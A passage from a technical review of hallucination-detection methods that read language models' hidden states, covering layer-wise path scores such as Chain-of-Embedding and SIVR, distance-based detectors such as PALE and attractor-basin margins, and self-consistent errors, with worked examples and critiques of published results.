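| Task | The direction varies between question sets, even for matched pairs |
| Layer | The share crosses 0.5 at some depth |
| Prompt and opening token | The direction changes when they are left out |
| Own or supplied text | The same pairs point in opposite directions for the two readers |

Researchers could run easier checks on existing data. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested a trained detector separately on four bands of text length, and its AUROC stayed between 0.955 and 0.980. *The First Token Knows* (2026) calculated the correlation between a confidence score and length, before and after controlling for correctness. For Llama, the correlation shrank from −0.16 to −0.02 on one question set but only from −0.23 to −0.18 on another. Both checks would also work for token spread, although neither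 was run on it.

Length may be part of how a model fails. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that an early error leads to further mistakes and more text. A detector could legitimately use that effect, but matching pairs on length would remove it. The experiment should therefore report results for random and matched pairs side by side, with the AUROC of token count alone for each.

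## Change and variance across layers

The token-based scores compare different tokens at the same layer. Another group of single-pass detectors measures how the hidden state of one answer changes from the first layer to the last.

In a 32-layer model, a state is updated 32 times, once by each layer. Part of each update comes from attention and the rest from a *feed-forward network*, which *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes as a memory that adds knowledge stored in the model's weights.

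Mir (2025) conjectures in *The Geometry of Truth* that the hidden state follows a smooth, converging path through the layers when the text is factual, and swings back and forth when it is hallucinated. A plausible reason is that when the weights store the right answer, the layers that retrieve it all push the state the same way. When the model is guessing, different layers may push the state toward different answers. The opposite is also arguable, since retrieving a fact may take large updates, and a model with nothing to retrieve may leave the state almost unchanged.

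A toy example shows what the measures can detect. Suppose a hidden state has a single coordinate, which takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 over four layers for one answer and 1, 3, 2, 4 for another.

| Measure | Steady path: 1, 2, 3, 4 | Wandering path: 1, 3, 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean step length | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| Mean step length divided by distance from start to end | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Mean cosine between one step and the next | 1 | −1 |
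| Variance across layers | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Variance ignores the order of the layers, so it is the same for both paths. Mean step length differs between them, but it would also rise if a steady path were longer. Only the cosine between successive steps measures turning directly.

Mir uses this cosine, along with step length and similarity to a sentence encoder's vector for the same text, and reports an AUROC of 0.96. Mir first maps the hidden states and the encoder's vector into a shared 256-dimensional space. Labelled examples train this mapping to bring the two together for factual text and push them apart for hallucinated text. Because this training is designed to create the difference that the method measures, the result doesn't show that raw hidden states converge for true text.

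*Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) measured path shape more directly, though across reasoning steps instead of layers. It studied COCONUT, a method in which a model reasons through a series of vectors instead of written words. Correct and incorrect paths were almost equally straight (0.22 and 0.21) and did not differ significantly in curvature. The points on correct paths were slightly more spread out, but spread distinguished correct from incorrect paths with an AUROC of only about 0.55.

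### Chain-of-Embedding

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, score the path without labels. They average the hidden states of all the answer's tokens at each layer, which gives a chain $h_0,h_1,\dots,h_L$ that starts before the first layer. For each pair of neighbouring layers they compute a step length and an angle:

$$M_\ell=\lVert h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell\rVert,\qquad A_\ell=\arccos\frac{h_{\ell+1}\cdot h_\ell}{\lVert h_{\ell+1}\rVert\,\lVert h_\ell\rVert}.$$

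This angle is between the vectors from the origin to successive states, not between successive steps. In the toy example it is zero throughout both paths, although the second path reverses direction twice.

With Qwen2-7B-Instruct, correct answers had longer steps and smaller angles on average, relative to the distance and angle between the start and end of the path. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compare this to human thought, in which careful deliberation takes a less direct route than quick intuition. The analogy is loose because the model applies the same number of layers to every token, so a longer path comes from larger updates rather than more updates.

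They also say that the distributions for correct and incorrect answers do not overlap. But step length alone had AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.76 for this model, which requires considerable overlap.

They combine the two features in two ways, and a high score predicts a correct answer in both. CoE-R subtracts the relative angle from the relative step length:

$$\text{CoE-R}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{M_\ell}{\lVert h_L-h_0\rVert}-\frac{A_\ell}{A(h_0,h_L)}\right),$$

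where $A(h_0,h_L)$ is the angle between the first and last states. CoE-C treats each step as an arrow in a plane, with length $M_\ell$ and direction $A_\ell$, and takes the length of the average arrow:

$$\text{CoE-C}=\frac{1}{L}\left|\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}M_\ell e^{iA_\ell}\right|.$$

CoE-C is the mean step length, reduced when the angles vary between layers. It doesn't always fall as the angles grow, although Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that it does. Adding the same amount to every angle rotates all the arrows together and leaves the length of their average unchanged. For example, two steps of length 2 give a CoE-C of 2.00 if both angles are 10° or both are 60°, but 1.81 if one is 10° and the other 60°. In the published ablation, CoE-C stayed within 2.4 points of step length alone for Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B.

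The main tests covered seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The table gives average AUROCs alongside those of the best of ten other label-free methods in each area.

| Area | Best other method | CoE-R | CoE-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.661 | 0.694 | 0.752 |
| Reasoning | 0.552 | 0.632 | 0.635 |
| Knowledge | 0.561 | 0.637 | 0.639 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.650 |

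The scores take about a millisecond to compute, compared with 12.6 seconds to generate an answer. But the averages don't show that CoE-R did worse than chance for Qwen1.5-7B in mathematics. Its AUROC was 0.384, even though step length alone reached 0.749. For this model, the angle must therefore have been strongly related to correctness in the opposite direction from the one CoE-R assumes.

### Drift of the key tokens

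Ding and colleagues object that averaging over all tokens ignores their different roles. Their drift score, which they combine with the dispersion score, follows only the tokens that receive the most attention from the answer's final token. At each layer $\ell$, they select a set $K_\ell$ of these tokens, average their hidden states, and measure how far the average moves to the next layer:

$$\bar h_\ell=\frac{1}{|K_\ell|}\sum_{t\in K_\ell}h_\ell^t,\qquad \text{Drift}=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\lVert\bar h_{\ell+1}-\bar h_\ell\rVert .$$

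They take large drift as a sign of a faithful answer, reasoning that each layer should refine the answer's main concepts. Low drift had an AUROC of 0.76 for detecting wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. On Belebele, its AUROC ranged from 0.60 for Qwen1.5-7B to 0.95 for the Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason. Combining drift with dispersion improved on the better of the two measures by 0.6 to 2.4 points. In a separate test with Qwen1.5-7B, detection was best with 40% to 50% of the tokens and worse with 10% or all of them.

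However, the score can rise even if no hidden state moves. The method selects new tokens at each layer, so the average shifts whenever the selection changes, and shifts more if the tokens are far apart. Drift therefore partly measures the spread between tokens, which may be one reason it points in the same direction as dispersion. The selection rule is also ambiguous. The pseudocode ranks tokens by the attention they receive from all tokens, not just the last, which favours early tokens because more tokens can attend to them.

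Answer length could affect both methods, because averaging over tokens cancels some of the movement. Suppose each token's state moves one unit, and the movements of different tokens have an average cosine similarity of 0.1. The average state then moves 0.44 units in a ten-token answer but only 0.33 in a 100-token answer. Wrong answers tend to be longer, so they could show less movement for this reason alone. CoE-R partly corrects for this by dividing by the distance from start to end, but CoE-C and drift do not. The length-matched experiment proposed in the previous section would show how much of their signal remains when answer length is controlled.

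### SIVR: learning the pattern from labels

*Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* criticises Chain-of-Embedding for assuming that correct answers move in the same way in every model and task. In its tests on SciQ, a set of science questions, CoE-R had an AUROC of 0.654 for Llama-3.2-3B but 0.323 for Llama-3.1-8B, so the same rule pointed in opposite directions for two models from one family. A simple classifier trained on the two CoE features of labelled answers did consistently better than the fixed formula. The features evidently contain information about correctness, but how they relate to it varies.

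The paper's alternative, *Sequential Internal Variance Representation* (SIVR), assumes only that uncertainty affects the spread of a token's states across layers. A classifier learns from labelled answers which patterns of spread indicate an error. The method has five steps:

1. For each token $t$ of the answer, collect its hidden states $h_t^0,\dots,h_t^L$ from all layers.
2. Compute their *generalised variance*, $v_t=\log\det(\Sigma_t+\alpha I)$, where $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance matrix of the states across layers and $\alpha$ is a small constant.
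3. Scale each state to length one, giving $\hat h_t^\ell$, and compute the *circular variance*:
$$c_t=1-\left\lVert\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\hat h_t^\ell\right\rVert .$$
4. Add the entropy of the model's probabilities for the token, $e_t$, and a ten-number summary of the hidden states.
5. Pass these features, in the order of the text, to a small transformer that outputs the probability that the answer is hallucinated.

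Generalised variance responds to differences in both length and direction, while circular variance responds only to direction. If $S$ is the average cosine between states at different layers, then

$$c_t=1-\sqrt{\frac{1+LS}{L+1}}.$$

With 33 states, an average cosine of 0.9 gives a circular variance of 0.05, and an average of 0.5 gives 0.28. Unlike the steps in Chain-of-Embedding, both variances use every pair of layers. But reordering the layers wouldn't change either variance, so they can't distinguish convergence from wandering.

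SIVR keeps the order of the tokens. The paper illustrates why with the false sentence "Praia is a city in Portugal, not a country". Praia is the capital of Cape Verde. Generalised variance starts high, settles, and then spikes at "Portugal". An average over the sentence would dilute that spike, and a score for the last token alone would miss it.

The researchers trained SIVR on 80% of each question set and tested it on the rest. The table compares its average AUROC with those of the label-free methods and two other trained detectors, SAPLMA and TAD. SAPLMA uses the last token's hidden state, and TAD uses attention weights and token probabilities.

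| Detector | Needs labels | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoE-R | No | 0.542 | 0.472 |
| CoE-C | No | 0.613 | 0.572 |
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.689 | 0.692 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.747 | 0.767 |
| TAD | Yes | 0.783 | 0.758 |
| SIVR | Yes | 0.795 | 0.809 |

SIVR took 0.26 seconds per TriviaQA question with the smaller model, compared with 5.2 seconds for semantic entropy. Many of the test sets contain only about 200 questions, so small differences on a single set mean little. With Llama-3.2-3B, SIVR was no better than guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (0.509).

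An ablation with Ministral-8B shows how much each kind of input contributes.

| Input to the classifier | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Generalised and circular variance | 0.713 |
| The two variances and token entropy | 0.763 |
| Ten-number summary of the hidden states | 0.747 |
| Full hidden states | 0.755 |
| All SIVR features, with a recurrent network | 0.738 |
| All SIVR features, with a transformer | 0.781 |

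Spread across layers is informative by itself, but adding token entropy, which comes from the model's output probabilities, improves the score by five points. On TriviaQA, it raises the AUROC from 0.699 to 0.838. Average token entropy alone reached 0.814 on that dataset without any training, so most of the signal there may have little to do with spread. Replacing the transformer classifier with a recurrent network lowers the score by more than four points.

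Learning from labels lets the detector adapt to differences between models in how spread relates to errors, but the learned pattern may not hold for other questions. When the researchers trained SIVR on one question set and tested it on another, its average AUROC fell by 14.7 points to 0.587. A classifier using only the two variances and entropy fell to 0.606, and one using only hidden states fell to 0.494. Token entropy, which is one of SIVR's inputs, averages 0.644 on the same seven question sets without any training, so SIVR did worse than entropy alone on unfamiliar questions.

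Wang, Zhang and colleagues found a similar trade-off with Llama-3-8B. ITI, a trained method, had an AUROC of 0.835 on TruthfulQA, which supplied its training data, compared with 0.747 for CoE-C. On GSM8K, ITI fell to 0.475 while CoE-C scored 0.712. A fixed rule such as CoE-C can therefore carry over to new tasks better than a trained detector, provided that its scores relate to correctness in the expected direction for the model in use.

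Trained path methods for longer reasoning have the same weakness. In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) train a detector on labelled reasoning traces to find the first wrong step in a single pass. They identify a change in the type of data as the main obstacle to using it in practice.

### Direction and distance

Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, tested whether right and wrong answers differ in how far or in which direction they move a hidden state. Each of 300 queries had one correct and one incorrect ending, each a single token. For example, a query about calling an ambulance in the United States ended with "911" or "999". Marín ran each model on the query alone and then with each ending. At every layer, he subtracted the final state of the query from the state at the answer token to get the answer's *displacement*.

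In LLaMA-2 13B, Mistral 7B and StableLM-2 1.6B, the average ratio of the two displacements' lengths stayed between 0.97 and 1.02 at the reported depths. Their directions differed much more. Halfway through the network, the average cosine between them was 0.69 in LLaMA-2, 0.65 in Mistral and 0.77 in StableLM-2. If two displacements are each 10 units long and have a cosine of 0.65, their endpoints are 8.4 units apart, but a score based only on length is 10 for both answers.

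This does not show that the change in direction represents truth, because any two different tokens may send the state in different directions. The experiment has no random-token control for this effect, but the 52 neutral queries, whose endings do not depend on facts, suggest that it is large. In LLaMA-2, the cosine between the states for the two endings fell to 0.59 on neutral queries and to 0.49 on queries that required specialised knowledge. Most of the divergence therefore appeared even when neither ending was factually wrong.

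Marín also copied the state from the correct run into the incorrect run, one layer at a time. On average, this barely changed how strongly LLaMA-2 favoured the correct token, so no single layer appeared to control the outcome.

A fourth model, Qwen2 1.5B, showed no effect. Its states for the two endings had a cosine similarity above 0.99 at every layer. Marín first suggested that such a small model lacks the mechanism, but in a July 2026 revision attributed the result to an artefact of the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. The original figures fit the later explanation, because when Marín measured how intermediate layers divided probability between the two answers, the correct answer's share for Qwen2 was 0.50 whichever ending the model received. The formula gives exactly this value if both endings begin with the same token and the software compares only that token.

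These results challenge Chain-of-Embedding only indirectly. Marín measures distance from the query to the answer at one layer, while Chain-of-Embedding measures distance from one layer to the next. Marín also compares two supplied endings to the same query, while Wang, Zhang and colleagues compare the model's own answers to different questions. Both findings could be correct if step length depends more on question difficulty or answer length than on whether the answer is true.

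Scores that record only how far a state moved, such as step length and drift, cannot detect a difference in direction. Adding angles or variances solves only part of the problem, because these depend only on how the states in one path relate to one another. If a wrong answer's path were an exact copy of the right answer's path, rotated about the origin, both would have the same step lengths, angles, and SIVR generalised and circular variances. A detector could distinguish the two paths only by comparing them with something outside the paths, such as a direction learned from labelled answers. Marín's trained classifiers suggest that such a direction carries over only partly between subjects. Their average AUROC was near 1.00 within a subject, but between 0.80 and 0.87 when the training and test queries came from different subjects.

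## Distance from known correct and incorrect examples

Some detectors save the hidden states of answers known to be correct, and sometimes of known errors, and measure how far a new answer's hidden state lies from them. This distance shows how closely the new answer resembles the stored ones. Unlike spread, which measures how far apart a group of states are regardless of where the group lies, distance depends only on the new state's location relative to the stored examples, and a detector can compute it for a single state.

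### Two kinds of distance

*Nearest-neighbour distance* is the distance from a new state $h$ to the closest stored state, $\min_i\lVert h-h_i\rVert$. It requires no assumptions about how the stored states are distributed, but the detector has to keep all of them.

*Mahalanobis distance* replaces the examples with a summary of their shape. If $\mu$ is the mean of the stored states and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, the distance is

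$$d_M(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)} .$$

This measures displacement in standard deviations of the stored states, so the same displacement counts for more in directions where they vary little. Many papers leave out the square root, but this doesn't change which of two states is closer.

Suppose the stored states have mean (0, 0), standard deviations of 4 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second, and no correlation between the axes.

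| New state | Euclidean distance to the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| (0, 2) | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The second state is closer than the first by Euclidean distance but four times as far away by Mahalanobis distance, because stored states almost never lie that far out along the second axis.

When the coordinates are uncorrelated, as they are here, Mahalanobis distance is Euclidean distance after the standardisation that Timkey and van Schijndel recommend. A few coordinates with very large variance therefore dominate comparisons less.

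### From unfamiliar images to wrong answers

Researchers used this distance to spot unfamiliar inputs before they used it to spot errors. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class of an image classifier's training images and scored a new image by its distance to the closest class. In one test, the classifier had been trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and the unfamiliar images showed house numbers. The distance had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for the classifier's top probability. Two adjustments raised the distance's AUROC to 0.991.

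*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to models that summarise or translate text. It also subtracted the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to general web text, so that the score would specifically reflect closeness to the training material. With a summariser trained on BBC articles, this relative distance detected articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.424 for a score based on the probability of the summary's words.

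These results concern where a text came from, not whether the output was right. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same distances did much worse than trivial baselines at picking out poor answers from large language models. Fitting the Gaussian to a large model's training text is also difficult, because that text is enormous and rarely public. Vazhentsev and colleagues instead fit it to tokens from answers that passed a quality check, so that it represents correct answers rather than familiar text. They average the distances of a new answer's tokens at each layer and train a linear regression to combine the layer averages.

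### PALE

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, store wrong answers as well as right ones, and have a language model write both. Their method, PALE, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, works in four steps:

1. Give a writing model, Claude in the main experiments, a question and an instruction to be helpful, harmless and detailed. Its reply becomes a truthful example.
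2. Tell the writing model that it is a "mature hallucination generator", give it the question and the right answer, and ask for a hallucinated answer. A filter prompt then asks a model to choose the better of two candidates.
3. Run the model under test over each question and answer, and reduce the hidden states to one vector. Fit one Gaussian to the truthful vectors and another to the hallucinated ones.
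4. Compute the Mahalanobis distance from a new answer's vector to each Gaussian, and subtract one distance from the other.

The method needs no new human labels, but step 2 needs a reference answer for every stored question. The accuracy of the truthful examples also depends on the writing model, because the truth prompt does not supply the right answer and the published filter prompt includes only the two candidates, without the question.

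Step 3 has too little data to estimate a full covariance matrix reliably. The matrix for a 4,096-coordinate state has about 8.4 million distinct entries, but TruthfulQA, one of the test sets, leaves only about 613 questions for fitting. Li and colleagues therefore keep only the five strongest directions of each cloud. A matrix built from five directions has no ordinary inverse in the full space, so the distance presumably ignores displacement in all other directions. The paper also defines the vector inconsistently, as an average over tokens in the description of the method and as the last token's state in the experimental settings.

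The published formula for step 4 has the wrong sign. It subtracts the truthful distance from the hallucinated distance, but the paper treats high scores as a sign of hallucination. Suppose an answer lies 3.0 from the truthful cloud and 2.4 from the hallucinated one. The published formula gives −0.6, which is below the cut-off of 0.15, so the detector would accept the answer even though it lies closer to the hallucinations. The reverse subtraction gives 0.6, and the detector would flag it. The paper's worked examples use the reverse subtraction. In one example, about where the company that bought the carmaker Aixam is based, the correct answer scores −0.21 and two wrong answers score 0.56 and 0.74.

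The table compares PALE with the best of eleven other detectors in each test. The figures are AUROCs, with the best competitor first.

| Question set | LLaMA | OPT-6.7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.818 → 0.732 | 0.678 → 0.742 | 0.737 → 0.837 |
| TriviaQA | 0.761 → 0.802 | 0.715 → 0.743 | 0.720 → 0.783 |
| CoQA | 0.744 → 0.579 | 0.713 → 0.786 | 0.706 → 0.790 |
| TyDi QA | 0.785 → 0.853 | 0.750 → 0.815 | 0.675 → 0.728 |

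PALE wins ten of the twelve comparisons, usually by several points. (The LLaMA column refers to "LLaMA-3.1-7B", but Meta did not release Llama 3.1 in that size.) It loses clearly with LLaMA on CoQA, where six other detectors beat it, including EigenScore at 0.718. On TruthfulQA with the same model, asking the model whether its answer was true did better. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the answers on two question sets, and PALE again beat the other methods, but they left out the self-evaluation method that had beaten it on TruthfulQA.

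The model was given the right answer when it wrote the stored hallucinations, so they may differ from the errors a model makes when it lacks the fact. An ablation on TruthfulQA fits this concern. Using both clouds improved average AUROC by 11.7% over truthful examples alone, but by 39.0% over hallucinated examples alone, so the truthful cloud evidently contributes more to detection. The two clouds may also differ in style, since the main truth prompt includes a request for detail and the main hallucination prompt doesn't. Results changed little across ten pairs of prompts, so they are less likely to be due to a quirk of one prompt.

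### Hallucination as a missing basin

PALE summarises all correct answers with one Gaussian, whereas Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, store a separate point for each fact. They argue that a learned fact creates an *attractor basin*, a region from which the model's computation moves hidden states toward the same point. If the model never learned the fact, the question has no basin and the hidden state drifts. When the model converts the final state into token probabilities, it can still give one token a high probability, so the answer looks confident.

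Liang and colleagues invented facts so that they would know exactly which ones a model had learned. They assigned a random five-digit code to each of 1,600 identifiers, from E000000 to E001599. They then trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, to make Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct produce the right code. The training questions used 53 different wordings.

For each identifier $i$, they averaged the final-layer states over several wordings to get a centre $m_i$. The *geometric margin* of a new question is its distance to the nearest centre, measured just before the model produces the first digit:

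$$\delta(x)=\min_i\lVert h(x)-m_i\rVert .$$

A large margin is a bad sign, despite its name. They also computed the *gap*, the distance to the second-nearest centre minus the distance to the nearest. A large gap means one fact stands out. The table gives averages for five kinds of question, along with the entropy of the model's probabilities for the first digit.

| Question | Correct | Margin | Gap | Entropy |
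|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained identifier | 100% | 22.0 | 111.4 | 0.00 |
| Trained identifier, new wording | 100% | 34.9 | 97.3 | 0.00 |
| Trained identifier, different code in the prompt | 32% | 102.2 | 39.5 | 0.11 |
| Untrained identifier | 0% | 133.1 | 9.4 | 0.38 |
| Untrained identifier, code in the prompt | 0% | 149.8 | 4.1 | 0.49 |

Over all 450 questions, the margin had an AUROC of 0.993 and entropy had 0.968. For the first and fourth rows alone, the figures were 1.000 and 0.981. Liang and colleagues emphasise a stricter test, in which a detector must catch all 100 hallucinations in the fourth row. To do this, entropy had to reject 99.5% of the correct answers, while the margin rejected none. This gap is much larger than the one in AUROC because the entropy cut-off must be low enough to catch the most confident hallucination, and about 13% of the hallucinations had entropy near zero.

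However, the task makes detection easy because every trained identifier has a stored centre and no untrained one does. Looking up the identifier in a list would also separate the two groups perfectly. The experiment does show that the hidden state can indicate whether an identifier was trained even when the output probabilities do not.

The evidence for basins is weaker, because distance to an average doesn't show whether nearby states move toward it. Liang and colleagues tested stability by adding noise to the model's input vectors. Recall stayed perfect with noise up to 0.5% of the vectors' length, but failed almost every time at 2%. This suggests a narrow stable region around each fact.

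A model can also recall facts without well-separated states. Liang and colleagues trained a model on a single wording, and it gave the right code for every identifier when prompted with that wording. But with 1,600 identifiers, the margin's AUROC was between 0.43 and 0.65 for adapters of the standard size, depending on which part of the network was trained. With only 25 identifiers, it was between 0.72 and 0.98. Both the crowding of many facts into the same space and the variety of wordings in training seem to matter.

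### The check on natural questions

Liang and colleagues repeated the test on facts the model had learned in ordinary training. They asked Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, without an adapter, 196 questions about capitals, official languages and continents, and it answered 149 correctly. For each correct fact, they averaged the states over three wordings to make a centre. The margin averaged 44.7 for correct answers and 87.5 for wrong ones, and it separated the two groups perfectly. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.622.

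This result is close to circular. Only correctly answered questions have centres, so only a correct answer can match the centre made from its own question. If the researchers had stored centres for 149 randomly chosen questions instead, the margin would probably have separated those from the remaining 47 almost as well. A fairer test would remove each question's own centre before scoring it.

Another of their tests comes closer to this. With centres from capital-city questions only, the margin had an AUROC of 0.528 on continents and 0.171 on official languages. Wrong answers about languages therefore usually lay closer to the stored centres than correct ones did. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, the capital-city centres gave an AUROC of 0.476. Centres from the 59 TruthfulQA questions that the model answered correctly gave 0.858, but that figure is circular in the same way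 as the main check.

Liang and colleagues also argue that the margin becomes more useful as models grow, because larger models make more of their mistakes confidently. On TriviaQA, the share of wrong answers with entropy below 0.1 rose from 0.3% in a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 21.2% in one with 14 billion. The evidence that the margin itself improves with size comes from very small networks that memorised 500 invented facts, so the improvement may not hold for language models.

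Other researchers take the opposite view, that a model hallucinates when it falls into a basin rather than when it lacks one. In *Hallucination Basins* (2026), pushing the states of factual answers toward such a basin made hallucination more likely. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) also describes a stable basin for hallucinated text and reports that correct trajectories are easy to disrupt. Corrupting a single step disrupted them in 87.5% of cases.

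The accounts may describe different moments. Liang and colleagues measure the margin before the first digit, when the state for an untrained identifier is far from every centre. When they followed 60 such questions as the model wrote its answer, the states for 31 ended up in another identifier's basin. These 31 had lower entropy than the rest (0.16 compared with 0.44). A state could therefore start with no basin of its own and then settle in a wrong one.

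### Three things that can go wrong

The stored examples have to resemble the questions that users ask. PALE still works fairly well when the stored and test questions come from different sets. Its published results for LLaMA average 0.686 in that case, compared with 0.742 when both come from the same set, although stored examples from TruthfulQA gave only 0.470 on CoQA.

A change of subject can do more damage. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, trained detectors on general questions and tested them on biomedical ones. SAPLMA, the classifier that uses the last token's hidden state, averaged 0.587 over four models, compared with 0.799 when it trained on biomedical questions. Yao and colleagues found that the average answer state moves between the two subjects, mostly along the direction of the question's own state. They remove that direction from the answer state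 $h_A$ by computing

$$v_\perp=h_A-\frac{h_A\cdot h_Q}{\lVert h_Q\rVert^2}\,h_Q ,$$

where $h_Q$ is the state at the end of the question. A classifier trained on $v_\perp$ averaged 0.755 on the unfamiliar subject, against 0.776 with biomedical training. These detectors learn a boundary instead of measuring a distance, but a distance from a fixed centre would be exposed to the same shift.

Mahalanobis distance suits a single, roughly elliptical cluster. Suppose half the stored correct answers cluster around (−10, 0) and half around (10, 0), and each cluster has a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The fitted Gaussian has its mean at (0, 0) and a variance of 101 along the first axis. A new state at (0, 0) gets a distance of zero, the best possible score, although no stored answer is near it, while a state at the centre of either cluster gets about 1. Nearest-neighbour distance would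 correctly show that (0, 0) is far from the stored answers.

Representations of answers may form separate clusters when the answers cover several subjects. Lee and colleagues could fit one Gaussian to each class of image, but free-form answers have no fixed classes. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021), which uses the same kind of fit to detect odd sentences, acknowledges that hidden states are sometimes not Gaussian but keeps the assumption for lack of a clear alternative.

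An unfamiliar input can be close to familiar ones in a model's internal representations. Ren and colleagues trained a translation model on a standard English–French collection and tested it on sentences from other sources, including legal and medical texts. For legal texts, the relative distance had an AUROC of 0.389 using the input and 0.355 using the translation. Both are below the chance level of 0.5, so the detector tended to rate legal sentences as more familiar than ordinary test sentences. Legal texts shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did, which may be why. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such failures are inherent in distances computed from a classifier's internal features, and that larger models and more data do not remove them.

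### Unfamiliar answers and wrong answers

Even a perfect measure of familiarity would not be a measure of truth. The invented identifiers provide an example of each without the other.

An untrained identifier is unfamiliar by construction. If the prompt says what its code is, the model only has to copy it, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without an adapter did so correctly more than 99% of the time. A detector that rejected every question without a stored centre would reject all of these correct answers. (The model failed on such questions in the table above because the adapter's training had destroyed its ability to read codes from the prompt.)

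A model can get an identifier wrong even when it is familiar from training. When the prompt gave a different code from the one in training, the adapted model produced the trained code only 32% of the time. The nearest centre still belonged to the right identifier in 96% of cases, and no measure based on a single state had an AUROC above 0.75. Liang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for popular misconceptions, which a model may have learned as firmly as any fact. The state then lies near a false stored pattern, and a wrong answer can fall inside the region of correct ones.

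Ren and colleagues use unfamiliarity, measured as a distance, to help decide whether to show a model's output. The model's own probabilities predicted the quality of its summaries and translations reasonably well when the texts resembled the training data. For other texts, combining those probabilities with the distance worked much better than using the probabilities alone.

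## Wrong answers that cluster and correct answers that scatter

A model's repeated answers to a question can agree or vary, whether they are right or wrong. Detectors that compare these answers rely on right answers agreeing and wrong ones varying.

| | Repeated answers agree | Repeated answers vary |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | "Marie Curie's country of birth?" Poland, every time | "Give me an example of an animal that lives in the desert." A camel, then a scorpion, then a lizard |
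| **Wrong** | Who has won the most Stanley Cups? LLaMA-7B named the Detroit Red Wings every time | Who was the father of some little-known person? A different name each time |

A detector that flags variation correctly handles the questions about Curie and the little-known father. It wrongly flags the answers about desert animals and misses the hockey error.

### Questions with several good answers

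The desert question comes from *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), which tested how 16 uncertainty methods perform when a question has more than one acceptable answer. The paper introduces 539 sets of three matched questions. The first question in each set has a single correct answer. The second has more than one, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out so much context that the model should ask what the user means.

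The paper scored each method by its *prediction rejection ratio*, which measures how much accuracy improves when a system discards the answers the method rates as most uncertain. A method that does no better than discarding answers at random scores 0, and an ideal method scores 1. Averaged over five models, semantic entropy scored 0.589 on questions with one correct answer and 0.429 on questions with several, and the other 15 methods also did worse on questions with several. None of the 16 uses hidden states, but EigenScore should have the same weakness because it rises with the number of distinct answers, so ten correct answers naming different desert animals would score much like ten different guesses.

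Ambiguous wording can have a similar effect. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", for which the reference answers include both "anagram" and "dyslexia". They found that errors became much more common as semantic entropy rose on clear questions, but that the error rate on ambiguous questions was about the same at low and high entropy. Ambiguous questions are common even in standard tests, making up about 16% of TriviaQA.

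Missing context can also make answers agree when they shouldn't. In *Why Don't You Know?*, uncertainty estimates were lower for questions that needed clarification, because the models tended to assume one interpretation instead of asking for clarification.

### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, gave self-consistent errors a testable definition. They take the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely token, then sample 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. If the first answer is wrong, they call it a self-consistent error when all 15 samples match it in meaning, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

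These errors occur even when the prompt contains the answer. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct gave identical outputs in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD. The paper proposes training the model to vary its answers when it is uncertain, which has the same aim as feature clipping.

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. The team then tested several detectors on four models and two question sets, SciQ and TriviaQA. The table gives the range of AUROCs.

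| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's own hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probes on its own and another model's hidden states | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

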